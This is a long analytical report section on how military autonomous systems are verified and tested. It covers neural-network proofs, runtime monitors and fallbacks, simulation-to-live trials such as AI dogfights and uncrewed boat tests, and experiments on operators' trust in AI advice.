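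In the problem most like the drone's, a network must still detect an object after small changes to the image. To make this manageable, the problem's designers used images of 52 by 52 pixels and replaced the main part of a standard detector with a much smaller network. A high-definition video frame has more than 750 times as many pixels. For language models and other very large general-purpose models, Zheng and colleagues advise against trying to prove the whole model correct. They prefer to verify the parts around it that have a clear specification, such as the rules for what it may pass to the rest of the system.

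Interest in these methods is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in the 2025 competition. Eleven took part in 2026. In both years, the best tools combined bounding and splitting on graphics processors.

A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The overall winner did so once, the tool in fourth place 94 times, and an unfinished newcomer 955 times. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the computer that runs the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that separate software can check.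 Until then, a programme that relies on a proof would benefit from repeating it with a second verifier.

### How runtime assurance works

Much of what a large network does cannot be proved correct, but engineers may still be able to prove something about the system around it. In runtime assurance, a checked monitor tracks a less trusted component and switches control to a safe fallback when a limit is near. British guidance on AI in military aircraft recommends such monitors. The Department of Defense describes the safeguard as a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to intervene.

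For an aircraft with a learned autopilot, the sequence might be:

1. The autopilot, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command several times a second.
2. A small conventional program, the monitor, reads the aircraft's height and rate of descent.
3. The monitor works out whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground if the autopilot kept control a little longer. This is the switching condition.
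4. If it could not, a fallback controller takes over, levels the wings and pulls up.
5. A return rule determines when the autopilot gets control back.

Suppose the aircraft is descending at 100 m/s. The monitor and the controls take half a second to react, and the fallback can then accelerate the aircraft upwards at 40 m/s². If v is the rate of descent, t the delay and a the acceleration, the height lost over flat ground is

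vt + v²/2a = 100 × 0.5 + 100²/80 = 50 + 125 = 175 m

The monitor must therefore switch above 175 metres, with a margin for error. The required height rises quickly with speed, and at 200 m/s the aircraft loses 600 metres.

A margin of 50 metres would put the switch at 225 metres. If the real pull-up is only 30 m/s², the aircraft loses 217 metres and just misses the ground. If instead the pull-up is as planned but the autopilot pushes the nose down during the half-second delay, raising the rate of descent to 110 m/s, the aircraft loses about 204 metres, which the margin also covers. If both happen together, the aircraft needs 254 metres and crashes. Engineers have to set the margin for the worst combination they consider possible, but a larger margin makes the monitor interrupt more flights that were never in danger.

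The rule for returning control to the autopilot also matters. If the autopilot regained control as soon as the aircraft climbed above 225 metres, it might immediately dive again, and the two controllers would keep taking over from each other. A better rule might require five seconds of level flight above 400 metres before returning control, and keep the autopilot switched off after a third takeover.

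This arrangement is attractive because the safety argument hardly depends on the autopilot. Engineers need to know the worst the autopilot can do during the delay, but not why. They can retrain it without redoing the argument, as long as the monitor, the fallback and the aircraft's performance stay the same.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) also describes filters, which alter an unsafe command as little as possible instead of switching to another controller. A filter can enforce several limits at once, whereas a switch usually handles only a few and tends to intervene earlier than necessary. But a filter needs access to low-level controls, which may belong to another supplier.

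A limit on height above flat ground is easy to define. The boundary between safe and unsafe has many more dimensions when it must account for hills, fuel, other aircraft and damage. The Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to describe that boundary and check it in real time. The monitor and fallback also need verification.

### The record in the air, under water and in orbit

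The best-established example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot does not act in time, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. One g of that offsets gravity, so the net acceleration is close to the 40 m/s² in the example.

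By 2019 the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving at least seven pilots, including a student who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. The saves are persuasive evidence because investigators can fairly easily work out from a recorded dive whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. However, a count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups, and the system protects only pilots who leave it switched on.

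Auto GCAS also contains no learned function, and the less trusted controller it monitors is the human pilot. The record of Auto GCAS supports the idea of a simple monitor and fallback on a combat aircraft, but provides no evidence about how often they would have to override a learned autopilot.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme applied similar ideas to learning-enabled systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes one of the programme's test cases, a small underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable. It has no satellite navigation, relies on sonar, and must cope with currents that are not fully predictable. Researchers verified the networks that label its sonar images and some aspects of how the sonar, controller and vehicle affect one another. They also used runtime monitors, simulations, and in-mission calculations of where the vehicle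 could end up. The case shows that engineers can combine these methods on a real vehicle, but how much safer they made it is unknown without a count of interventions and failures.

Hobbs and colleagues flew a learned controller in orbit on a CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. The controller had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a required direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the steering hardware. In the processor tests, they found an error in the pointing calculation and discovered that the controller was sending commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between them.

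In orbit, the Sun moved close to the required pointing direction. The controller turned the sensor away and kept to the 45-degree limit, which caused it to miss its pointing target after about 1,250 seconds. The team also had a "watchdog", a statistical model that predicts the network's performance from its internal responses. When they ran it on the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the controller missed the target. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one episode.

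The team left the performance of the safeguard that enforces hard limits for a later paper. A well-behaved controller gives a safeguard nothing to correct, so testers have to create faults on purpose. Farrell and colleagues describe another case, involving a robotic arm for capturing space debris, in which researchers did this and their monitors could detect the faults. Tests on physical hardware also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

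### What a monitor cannot measure

A runtime safeguard needs a limit that it can measure and a safe state to fall back on. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store and has both. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and at a higher threshold it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. Altitude and airspace boundaries are also measurable limits.

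No sensor measures whether an object is a lawful target. A camera can help to estimate a vehicle's length, but it may not show that the crew has surrendered or that wounded people are inside. The law also requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which depends on plans that no onboard computer can observe. Zheng and colleagues are not writing about targeting, but a target's lawfulness fits their general description of properties that are hard to monitor because they depend on hidden states, future behaviour or information that is unavailable at the time.

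Engineers could use a second neural network as the monitor, but it would need the same kind of evidence as the first, and the same disguise might fool both. If they could write a simple, checked program that recognised lawful targets, they would use it to choose the targets instead of the network. A person can also act as the monitor, but the safeguard is then limited by that person's information, attention and time.

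Fallback actions can also be dangerous in combat. A pull-up that saves an aircraft from a hillside may lift it out of the valley that was hiding it from enemy radar. A drone that flies home when its radio link fails may lead the enemy to the company operating it. If a ship's defensive gun holds fire whenever its monitor gives an uncertain result, a missile 3 kilometres away and travelling at 300 m/s will reach the ship ten seconds later. An enemy can trigger a fallback deliberately. If every drone turns for home when it loses satellite navigation, one jammer can make them all leave.

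Designers could provide several fallbacks, such as returning, landing or continuing on the last approved route. But the right choice depends on where the enemy is and what the company is doing, so the monitor again needs information it may not have.

### Limits on place, time and target class

One reply is that a safeguard can prevent much harm without recognising a lawful target. A checked program can block an attack outside a set area, after a set time or on an object of the wrong size. Suppose an army puts a single warhead on a larger drone and lets a network choose the target. The safeguard permits an attack only within a square 2 kilometres across, for 20 minutes, on an object between 6 and 10 metres long.

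If these limits hold, the drone will not aim at a school 5 kilometres away, however badly the network fails. The size limit excludes people on foot and most cars, and a single warhead allows only one strike. If the square covers open sea or a valley that civilians left weeks ago, the remaining risk to civilians may be very small.

The limits are much weaker over farmland. A bus, a combine harvester and a large ambulance can all be between 6 and 10 metres long. An ambulance travelling at 36 kilometres an hour could get from the edge of the square to the centre in 100 seconds, so checking that the area is empty at the start does not ensure that it stays empty for the full 20 minutes. A shorter period would reduce the risk but leave the drone less time to find anything.

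A limit on target class helps only if the safeguard can measure the class independently of the network it is supposed to restrain. It may be able to measure an object's length this way, provided the drone knows its distance from the object. A rule such as "armoured vehicles only" does not help if the same network decides what counts as an armoured vehicle.

The geographical limit depends on knowing the drone's position, and satellite navigation is an obvious target for enemy jamming. Jamming is also a hazard outside war. *When GPS Fails* (Godlewski, 2026) discusses a preliminary report by US accident investigators on the possible role of military signal jamming in a fatal air ambulance crash. Suppose the drone falls back on motion sensors, and its position error grows by a metre every second. After five minutes it could be 300 metres from its calculated position, so it would have to keep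 that position at least 300 metres inside each edge, which leaves 49% of the square. After 1,000 seconds no usable area is left, with more than three minutes still to run. A false navigation signal is worse, because the safeguard may not detect the error.

The time limit is the most robust because an onboard clock needs no outside signal. But when the 20 minutes end, the drone still carries a live warhead. It must then fly back over friendly troops, land where the enemy or a child might find it, or destroy itself above ground that someone has judged empty.

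## What simulation and live trials show about the whole system

A network can score well on withheld images and still be of little use to the corporal's company. The drone also has to hold its camera steady in gusting wind, send its boxes over a weak radio link, and leave her enough time to act on them. If it circles back for a second look at a hedge, it uses more battery and may give away the company's position. Testers therefore have to run the whole system in its surroundings, and they usually start with simulated ones.

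### From a computer to a test range

The Department of Defense distinguishes live, virtual and constructive participants in a test. Live participants are real people and equipment in real places. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive simulation the people are simulated too. Live-virtual-constructive testing combines the three. For example, testers could fly the real drone over an empty range, insert computer-generated tanks into its video, and have a corporal in a simulator 500 kilometres away respond to the boxes. The Department advises programmes to start with mostly constructive tests and add virtual and live parts as the system matures.

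Before risking the final aircraft, engineers can also run its software on a surrogate aircraft whose behaviour they already know well. The Department describes a progression from simulated physics to a small uncrewed aircraft, then a modified fighter, then the operational aircraft. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply useful position data.

| Stage | What is real | Faults it finds well | What testers still assume |
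|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive simulation | The software | Gross errors across thousands of situations | Physics, sensors and people |
| Bench test | Software and onboard computer | Late or missing messages | Movement and weather |
| Surrogate flight | Air, wind and vibration | Poor control, unstable manoeuvres | That the final aircraft behaves like the substitute |
| Live trial of the final system | Everything except the war | Integration and handling faults | What the enemy will do |

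Most test runs are simulated. If a simulation runs 100 times faster than real time, 1,000 ten-minute flights take 100 minutes. But some decision software only works properly in real time, so the Department warns that speeding up the test may make it less realistic.

### Checking the simulator

Testers also need evidence that a simulator is fit for its purpose, and the Pentagon has a separate instruction on the verification, validation and accreditation of simulators. Validation here means comparing the simulator's results with the real world, and accreditation is an official decision to accept it for a particular purpose. A simulator that predicts battery use well may be unsuitable for testing whether a network recognises tanks.

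The most convincing way to validate a simulator is to predict a flight, fly it and compare the results. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone's return trip will use 20% of its charge in calm air and 26% against a headwind of 10 metres a second. The actual flights use 21% in calm air and 34% against the headwind. The calm-air prediction was good, but something is wrong with the model of drag or of the motors at high power. Engineers can adjust the model until it matches both flights, but they then need to test it on new flights in other winds, for the same reason that they need to test a network on images it was not trained on.

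If the test range never has winds above 10 metres a second, a simulation's prediction for 15 is an extrapolation. Programmes most want simulation for situations too rare, dangerous or secret to try for real, such as an enemy's new jammer, but those situations have the least data to check the simulation against.

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give programmes common, validated simulation tools, possibly including models of enemy threats, so that each programme does not build its own. This would save a lot of duplicated work, but any error in a shared threat model would spread to every programme that used it.

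### What the reality gap does to a learned controller

The difference between performance in simulation and in the world is called the reality gap, or sim-to-real gap. Leaving even a small detail out of a simulator, such as a measurement delay, can matter. Suppose wind has pushed a drone 10 metres off its line, and at each step its controller corrects 80% of the error it measures. In a simulator without delays, the error shrinks from 10 metres to 2 and then to 0.4. If the real measurement is one step old, the same rule gives errors of 10, 2, −6, −7.6, −2.8 and 3.3 metres, so the drone weaves back and forth across its line.

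An engineer who wrote that rule by hand could see the problem and reduce the 80%, but a network trained by reinforcement learning has no such number to adjust. Training also rewards whatever scores well in the simulator, including manoeuvres that work only because the simulator is wrong.

A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies quantities such as mass, drag and delay during training so that the controller learns to cope with a range of values. This method helps when the designers thought to vary the relevant quantity and its real value lies within the range they used.

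A civilian trial in France shows how to measure the gap between simulated and live performance. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a controller for a 36-kilogram boat that collects floating waste. They used one simulator for training and checked the controller in a second with independent physics, in case it had learned the quirks of the first. They then ran 210 simulated trials and 210 matching trials on the water, under 14 kinds of disturbance.

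The boat reached its targets to within centimetres. Performance suffered mainly because the simulator did not model the thrusters accurately enough. The team had measured thrust at fixed settings, but a microcontroller on the boat also limited how fast motor commands could change. They fed the controller simulated detections both in simulation and on the water so that camera errors would not affect the comparison between the two. They tested the real camera separately, in a search-and-capture task.

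When a trial doesn't test perception and control separately, a failure can be impossible to interpret. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a small aircraft had trouble keeping a moving target in its camera's view, and the team could not tell whether the controller or the perception was at fault. They switched to virtual targets, flying six engagements against a stationary one and eight against a moving one, and the controller behaved much as it had in simulation. In real flight, however, the aircraft continued through the target and sometimes turned violently to find it again. Training had never included this situation because simulated engagements ended when the aircraft reached the target.

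The gap between simulation and experiment can also be modest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared several flight controllers using the integral of t·|e(t)|, which penalises an error e more heavily the longer it lasts. Every algorithm scored 35–60% worse in experiments than in simulation, but all the controllers eventually settled on their targets.

### Simulated dogfights

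The best-documented military case is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which DARPA began in 2019 to develop trusted autonomy for air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulated contests that came first. The authors' employer, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), built the arena from open-source flight software and supplied practice opponents. These ranged from a simple one that flew straight and level to an advanced agent that learned by self-play, fighting earlier versions of itself. Once this agent won often enough, the laboratory froze a copy, added it to the pool of opponents and continued training.

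Eight teams entered agents, which fought the laboratory's own in November 2019 and January 2020, then one another in May. In the final that August, the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

The result showed that a program could learn the geometry of a dogfight, but it was weak evidence of superiority. Five wins out of five are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true win rate as low as 55% against that pilot in that simulator. The agents also had perfect knowledge of their opponent's position, and the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. A real pilot who flew that way might break the aircraft.

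### Into a real fighter

DARPA's ACE program planned to move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft, but it skipped that stage and went straight to the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to fly like other aircraft. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) estimates that this saved a year or more. Skipping the stage was reasonable because pilots on board could disconnect the AI.

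ACE and an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) programme shared the aircraft's 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Both programmes' agents fought simulated enemies, AFRL's at long range and ACE's at close range. ACE alone used software from four developers. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, and the laboratory's team could revise an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours, according to AFRL. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

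In September 2023 VISTA flew against a human pilot in another F-16 for two weeks. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart. Under rules described in Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, the pilots would stop an engagement if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or the two came within 1,000 feet of each other.

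Shield AI also describes the standard an agent had to meet before it could fly. In simulation, it had to win more than 90% of the fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. Engineers also measured its smoothness of control and gun accuracy. In early flights, the agent still closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, a problem these scores had missed. Test pilots suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance, the engineers added it to the training, and later flights went better.

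### What the flights established

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights came before the dogfights, whereas Kohler and Defense News (2024) include the dogfights in that total. The safety pilots never had to take over. The Test Pilot School's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, said the agents broke none of the training rules that protect pilots, The Debrief reports.

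If one version of the software had made all 21 flights, and the flights were independent, the zero-failure rule would support a claim that pilots need to intervene on fewer than about 13% of flights. Because the software changed so often, even that claim is too strong. The record does support the claim that a careful team can test learned controllers in a fighter without an accident, which DARPA's programme manager said was the purpose.

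The dogfights are weak evidence of who would win a war. Officials kept the results secret but disclosed that the human-flown F-16 had sent its position to the AI-flown VISTA by data link throughout, according to TWZ, a defence news site. The data contained some noise, but an enemy would not share its position at all. Valpiani defended the arrangement as a way to isolate one variable at a time, which is sound test practice. The headline claim that AI had fought a human pilot in the air was true, but the data link spared the AI the hardest part of the problem, which is locating the opponent.

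Flight testing was still worthwhile. Until you fly, "it's all guesswork," Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Fortune (2024). But good test results did not lead to approval for service. Valpiani said in April 2024 that there was no route to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

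### Sensors and missiles

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the things VISTA still lacked. Engineers have since partly addressed the lack of real sensors.

In the Have Heat tests in April 2026, an agent used an infrared sensor on VISTA to find a T-38 training jet and steer towards it. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system, reported 27 intercepts over eight flights but did not say how many the agent attempted. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, they would show only that fewer than about 11% of such attempts fail, and that limit could be as high as 31% if results within a flight tend to be similar. A trainer is also easier to follow than a fighter that releases flares or hides in cloud. The tests were still important because the agent had to rely on imperfect information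 from the aircraft's own sensor.

Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that testers in a parallel effort flew an agent from an outside supplier and tried improved safety rules that keep an aircraft within limits set by its users. Ground testing for both efforts took three months.

Another project, Have Remy, trained an agent to evade missiles. After billions of simulated missions, it flew "over 100 test points", which Lockheed Martin said demonstrated robust transfer from simulation. A test point is one planned manoeuvre or condition, and a single flight can include many. The Aviationist (2026) noted that it was unclear how the flights related to the agent's retraining. Outsiders cannot judge the claim without knowing the number of flights, the number of versions and the share of missiles evaded. When the agent behaved unexpectedly in flight, engineers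 recreated the behaviour in simulation before they changed the software. This method is worth copying because it tests the simulator as well as the agent.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force wants these abilities for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. Their flight software keeps them in the air, while separate mission autonomy software decides how to carry out a task. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had integrated mission autonomy software on both prototypes: Collins Aerospace's on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on Anduril's YFQ-44A. Buying the two kinds of software separately makes either easier to replace, but adds an interface where faults can arise.

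In July 2023, AFRL had already flown an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie for three hours to test learned agents. The newer jets are closer to service. Pre-production versions of both newer jets took part in an operational test at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July 2026, with Dutch personnel present, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. The Air Force is using them to work out tactics before it fields the first operational aircraft, which it hopes to do by 2030. It expects people to keep authorising lethal attacks for the foreseeable future.

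This tests usefulness better than a dogfight staged by researchers, because operational units have to launch, direct and recover the aircraft. But TWZ gives no rates of failed tasks or operator interventions, so the test is evidence that the programme has reached this stage, not of how well the autonomy works.

### Boats that stalled and collided

Trials of uncrewed boats have gone less smoothly. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix its software, a second boat from another manufacturer hit it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea, where he was rescued. Reuters reported both accidents that August. A person familiar with them blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats'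 own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

The Wall Street Journal reported that in another Navy exercise that May, more than a dozen boats rejected their commands and stopped, as their fail-safe required. The drifting boats then became a hazard to other vessels.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a learned function failed. A boat that accelerates under tow suggests a failure of command or handling, and a boat that rejects valid commands suggests an interface problem. Better image recognition would not have prevented either. The second boat's failure to avoid the first might have involved perception, but the public reports don't contain enough information to tell. An investigator would need the raw sensor data, the list of objects the software had detected, the commands it issued and the movements of the rudder and engine. These records could distinguish a perception failure,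 in which the software never detected the stalled boat, from a failure elsewhere, in which it detected the boat and ordered a turn that the rudder did not make.

These trials did their job, in the sense that they exposed serious faults before a war did.

### Common faults, rare faults and a thinking enemy

Even a short trial is good at finding common faults. Fifteen independent flights have a 96% chance of revealing a fault that affects one flight in five, but only a 1.5% chance of revealing one that affects one flight in 1,000. A trial that finds no faults therefore shows that a system is not plainly unfit, but the system could still have a fault that a large force would meet every week.

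Simulation can search for rare faults, but only those its model can produce. For example, a simulator that doesn't model salt water getting into a connector will never show the resulting failures.

The enemy is even harder to represent. Soldiers who play the enemy for two weeks follow safety rules, want to avoid injury and often use their own army's equipment. A real enemy can study captured drones for months and change its methods after each success. Free play, in which opponents may try anything safe and see the results before trying again, is much more informative than a scripted exercise.

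### Whether to field first or test first

Some advocates of rapid fielding conclude that forces should put systems into use early and learn from the results. Their best argument is that waiting is less safe than it looks. A two-year trial may measure performance against an enemy who has since changed tactics, and soldiers who go without a useful drone in the meantime face more danger. Users also find problems that engineers did not foresee. The Pentagon is moving toward early fielding. Its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed forces, should reach initial capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The department has meanwhile cut its test oversight.

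However, a force can only learn from using a system if someone can tell when the system was wrong. An operator will notice when it marks a tractor as a tank, but may never learn about a tank it missed. Units under fire also keep poor records, and those that lose a battle may keep none. If the manufacturer then decides what counts as a failure, the force can draw the wrong conclusions even from a great deal of experience.

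Early use also exposes civilians, neighbouring units and others who never agreed to the experiment to risk. Once a force has bought thousands of systems and built its tactics around them, a bad result is harder to act on.

The VISTA programme suggests that testing can be fast. Its team went from installing the first agents to dogfights with a human pilot in less than a year, and often revised software within a day. CNAS argues that test safety rules should take into account that losing an uncrewed system does not endanger a crew, which would let testers take more risks with the machine and finish sooner. The Department of Defense separately encourages experiments that explore what a system can do, without treating them as certification. Problems arise when a force later cites such an experiment as proof.

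A sensible compromise for the unarmed drone would be to run independent trials for a few weeks to catch gross faults, then give it to a few companies that keep their existing scouts and record what the drone misses. If the drone proves useless, the army will have lost little. The case for early use is much weaker for a weapon that selects its own targets, because its first serious error may kill people and nobody may be able to find out why it fired. Such a weapon should go through independent trials first, even though they cannot reveal everything that would go wrong in a war.

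## What experiments and surveys show about operators' trust

The drone's value to a company depends largely on how the corporal responds to the network's boxes. If she accepts every box, the network in effect chooses what she reports, and if she ignores them all, the drone is no more useful than an ordinary camera drone. Researchers have studied how people respond to this kind of advice, but they often measure different things and call them all trust.

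### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on.

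Too much trust in automation leads to misuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Calibrated trust avoids both overtrust and distrust, but it takes more than an accurate idea of the system's average performance. If a drone's detection network does worse under trees, a corporal who knows only its overall detection rate will search open fields too carefully and woods too little. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks specificity because it does not change with the situation.

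Studies of trust measure at least three things, and a result for one does not establish the others.

| What researchers measure | Usual method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ratings on a questionnaire | Whether people act on their ratings |
| Reliance | How often people follow the machine | Whether they were right to follow it |
| Appropriate reliance | Decisions compared with known answers | Whether the result holds for other tasks and error rates |

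### When a person makes a machine's answers worse

Suppose the network gives the right answer 90% of the time. The corporal accepts 95% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. Together they are right

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875

or 87.5% of the time, which is worse than the network alone. Out of 1,000 answers, she corrects 20 errors but also overrules 45 right answers. To break even, she would have to correct 45 of the 100 errors, or 45%.

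In general, if the machine is right with probability a, and the operator accepts a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, she improves on the machine only if

c > a(1 − k) / (1 − a)

The table keeps the corporal's habits the same and changes the network.

| Network right | Network and corporal right | Share of errors she must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.5% | 12% |
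| 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 94.3% | Impossible |

The corporal's corrections improve a poor network's results but make the best network's results worse, because in every 1,000 answers she overrules about 50 that are right and there are only ten errors to correct.

This helps to explain two results that seem to conflict. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. In the US Army's test on satellite images, analysts working with an algorithm did better than either did alone. Only 44% of the algorithm's alerts were right, so an operator who accepts 95% of the right alerts would need to reject only 4% of the wrong ones to improve on it. Trained analysts with a clear image can reject far more than that.

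The calculation assumes only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one. If the corporal had to name the type of vehicle, she could reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. The calculation also assumes that her habits stay the same as the network improves, and that she contributes nothing else, such as spotting a vehicle the network never marked.

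Finally, the share of right answers counts all errors equally. Suppose the 1,000 answers are boxes marking suspected targets, and the company shells every one she confirms. Her review then loses 45 real targets and prevents 20 mistaken strikes. A commander could reasonably prefer that to no review, even though it lowers the share of right answers.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The largest experiment on military advice from AI tested members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, and its opposite, algorithm aversion.

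Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told participants either that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

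Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people who knew least about AI switched their answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They read this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge produces overconfidence. People who did well on the practice questions also switched less often, with a rate of 18% for those with a perfect score and over 25% for those with no right answers.

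Describing an AI adviser as well tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. Harder rounds, which gave participants less time or hid more features, raised it by about 3.5 points, but they always came last, so tiredness may also have contributed.

Switching measures reliance, and much of it may have been sensible. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants were right 53% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to follow an adviser that has reportedly been tested extensively. The curve therefore describes how willing people with different backgrounds are to take advice, but it is weaker evidence of how often they accept advice they could see was wrong.

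### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, complete the same task in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Average result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
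| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

(A summary elsewhere in the paper gives higher overall switching rates, 14% and 23%, but the ratio is similar.)

The cadets and civilians reported almost the same trust but behaved quite differently, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the main result. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while many more civilians agreed than disagreed.

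Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The earlier study found that skill at the task reduces switching, and these rates do not adjust for skill. Also, the civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a common subject of conversation. The researchers argue that this matters little because the task requires no knowledge of technology.

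The more interesting finding for armed forces is the cadets' response to the testing descriptions, which suggests that future officers will take test evidence into account if somebody tells them about it. But the experiment could not show that doing so made them more accurate, because the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right than the other. Responding to such descriptions is sensible, but in the field it helps only if they are true.

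### What senior officers say they would trust

Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will draw its generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of AI used in a large war against an equally strong opponent. The survey randomly varied nine features of these descriptions, such as the AI's purpose, its precision, and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

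Officers' average trust was 0.68 when a person shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. Whether the system was on the ground, in the air or in space made no measurable difference. Average trust was lowest, at 0.47, for descriptions with the most civilian deaths.

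The survey is valuable because few researchers get access to such officers, and because varying many features at once makes it harder for respondents to give the answer they think is expected. However, the strongest influence on trust was the number of civilian deaths, which a commander does not yet know when deciding whether to use a system. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology, but the officers only rated descriptions, and no one had to delay an attack or risk a unit because of their ratings.

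Nearly all the average ratings were above the neutral point of 0.5, yet Lushenko (2024) wrote in *Trust but verify* that service members overall questioned the merits of teaming with machines. Both descriptions are fair, since a rating of 0.6 is only weakly favorable. Lushenko reports that a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues found that senior British officers weighed largely similar factors.

### Pilots who use the real thing

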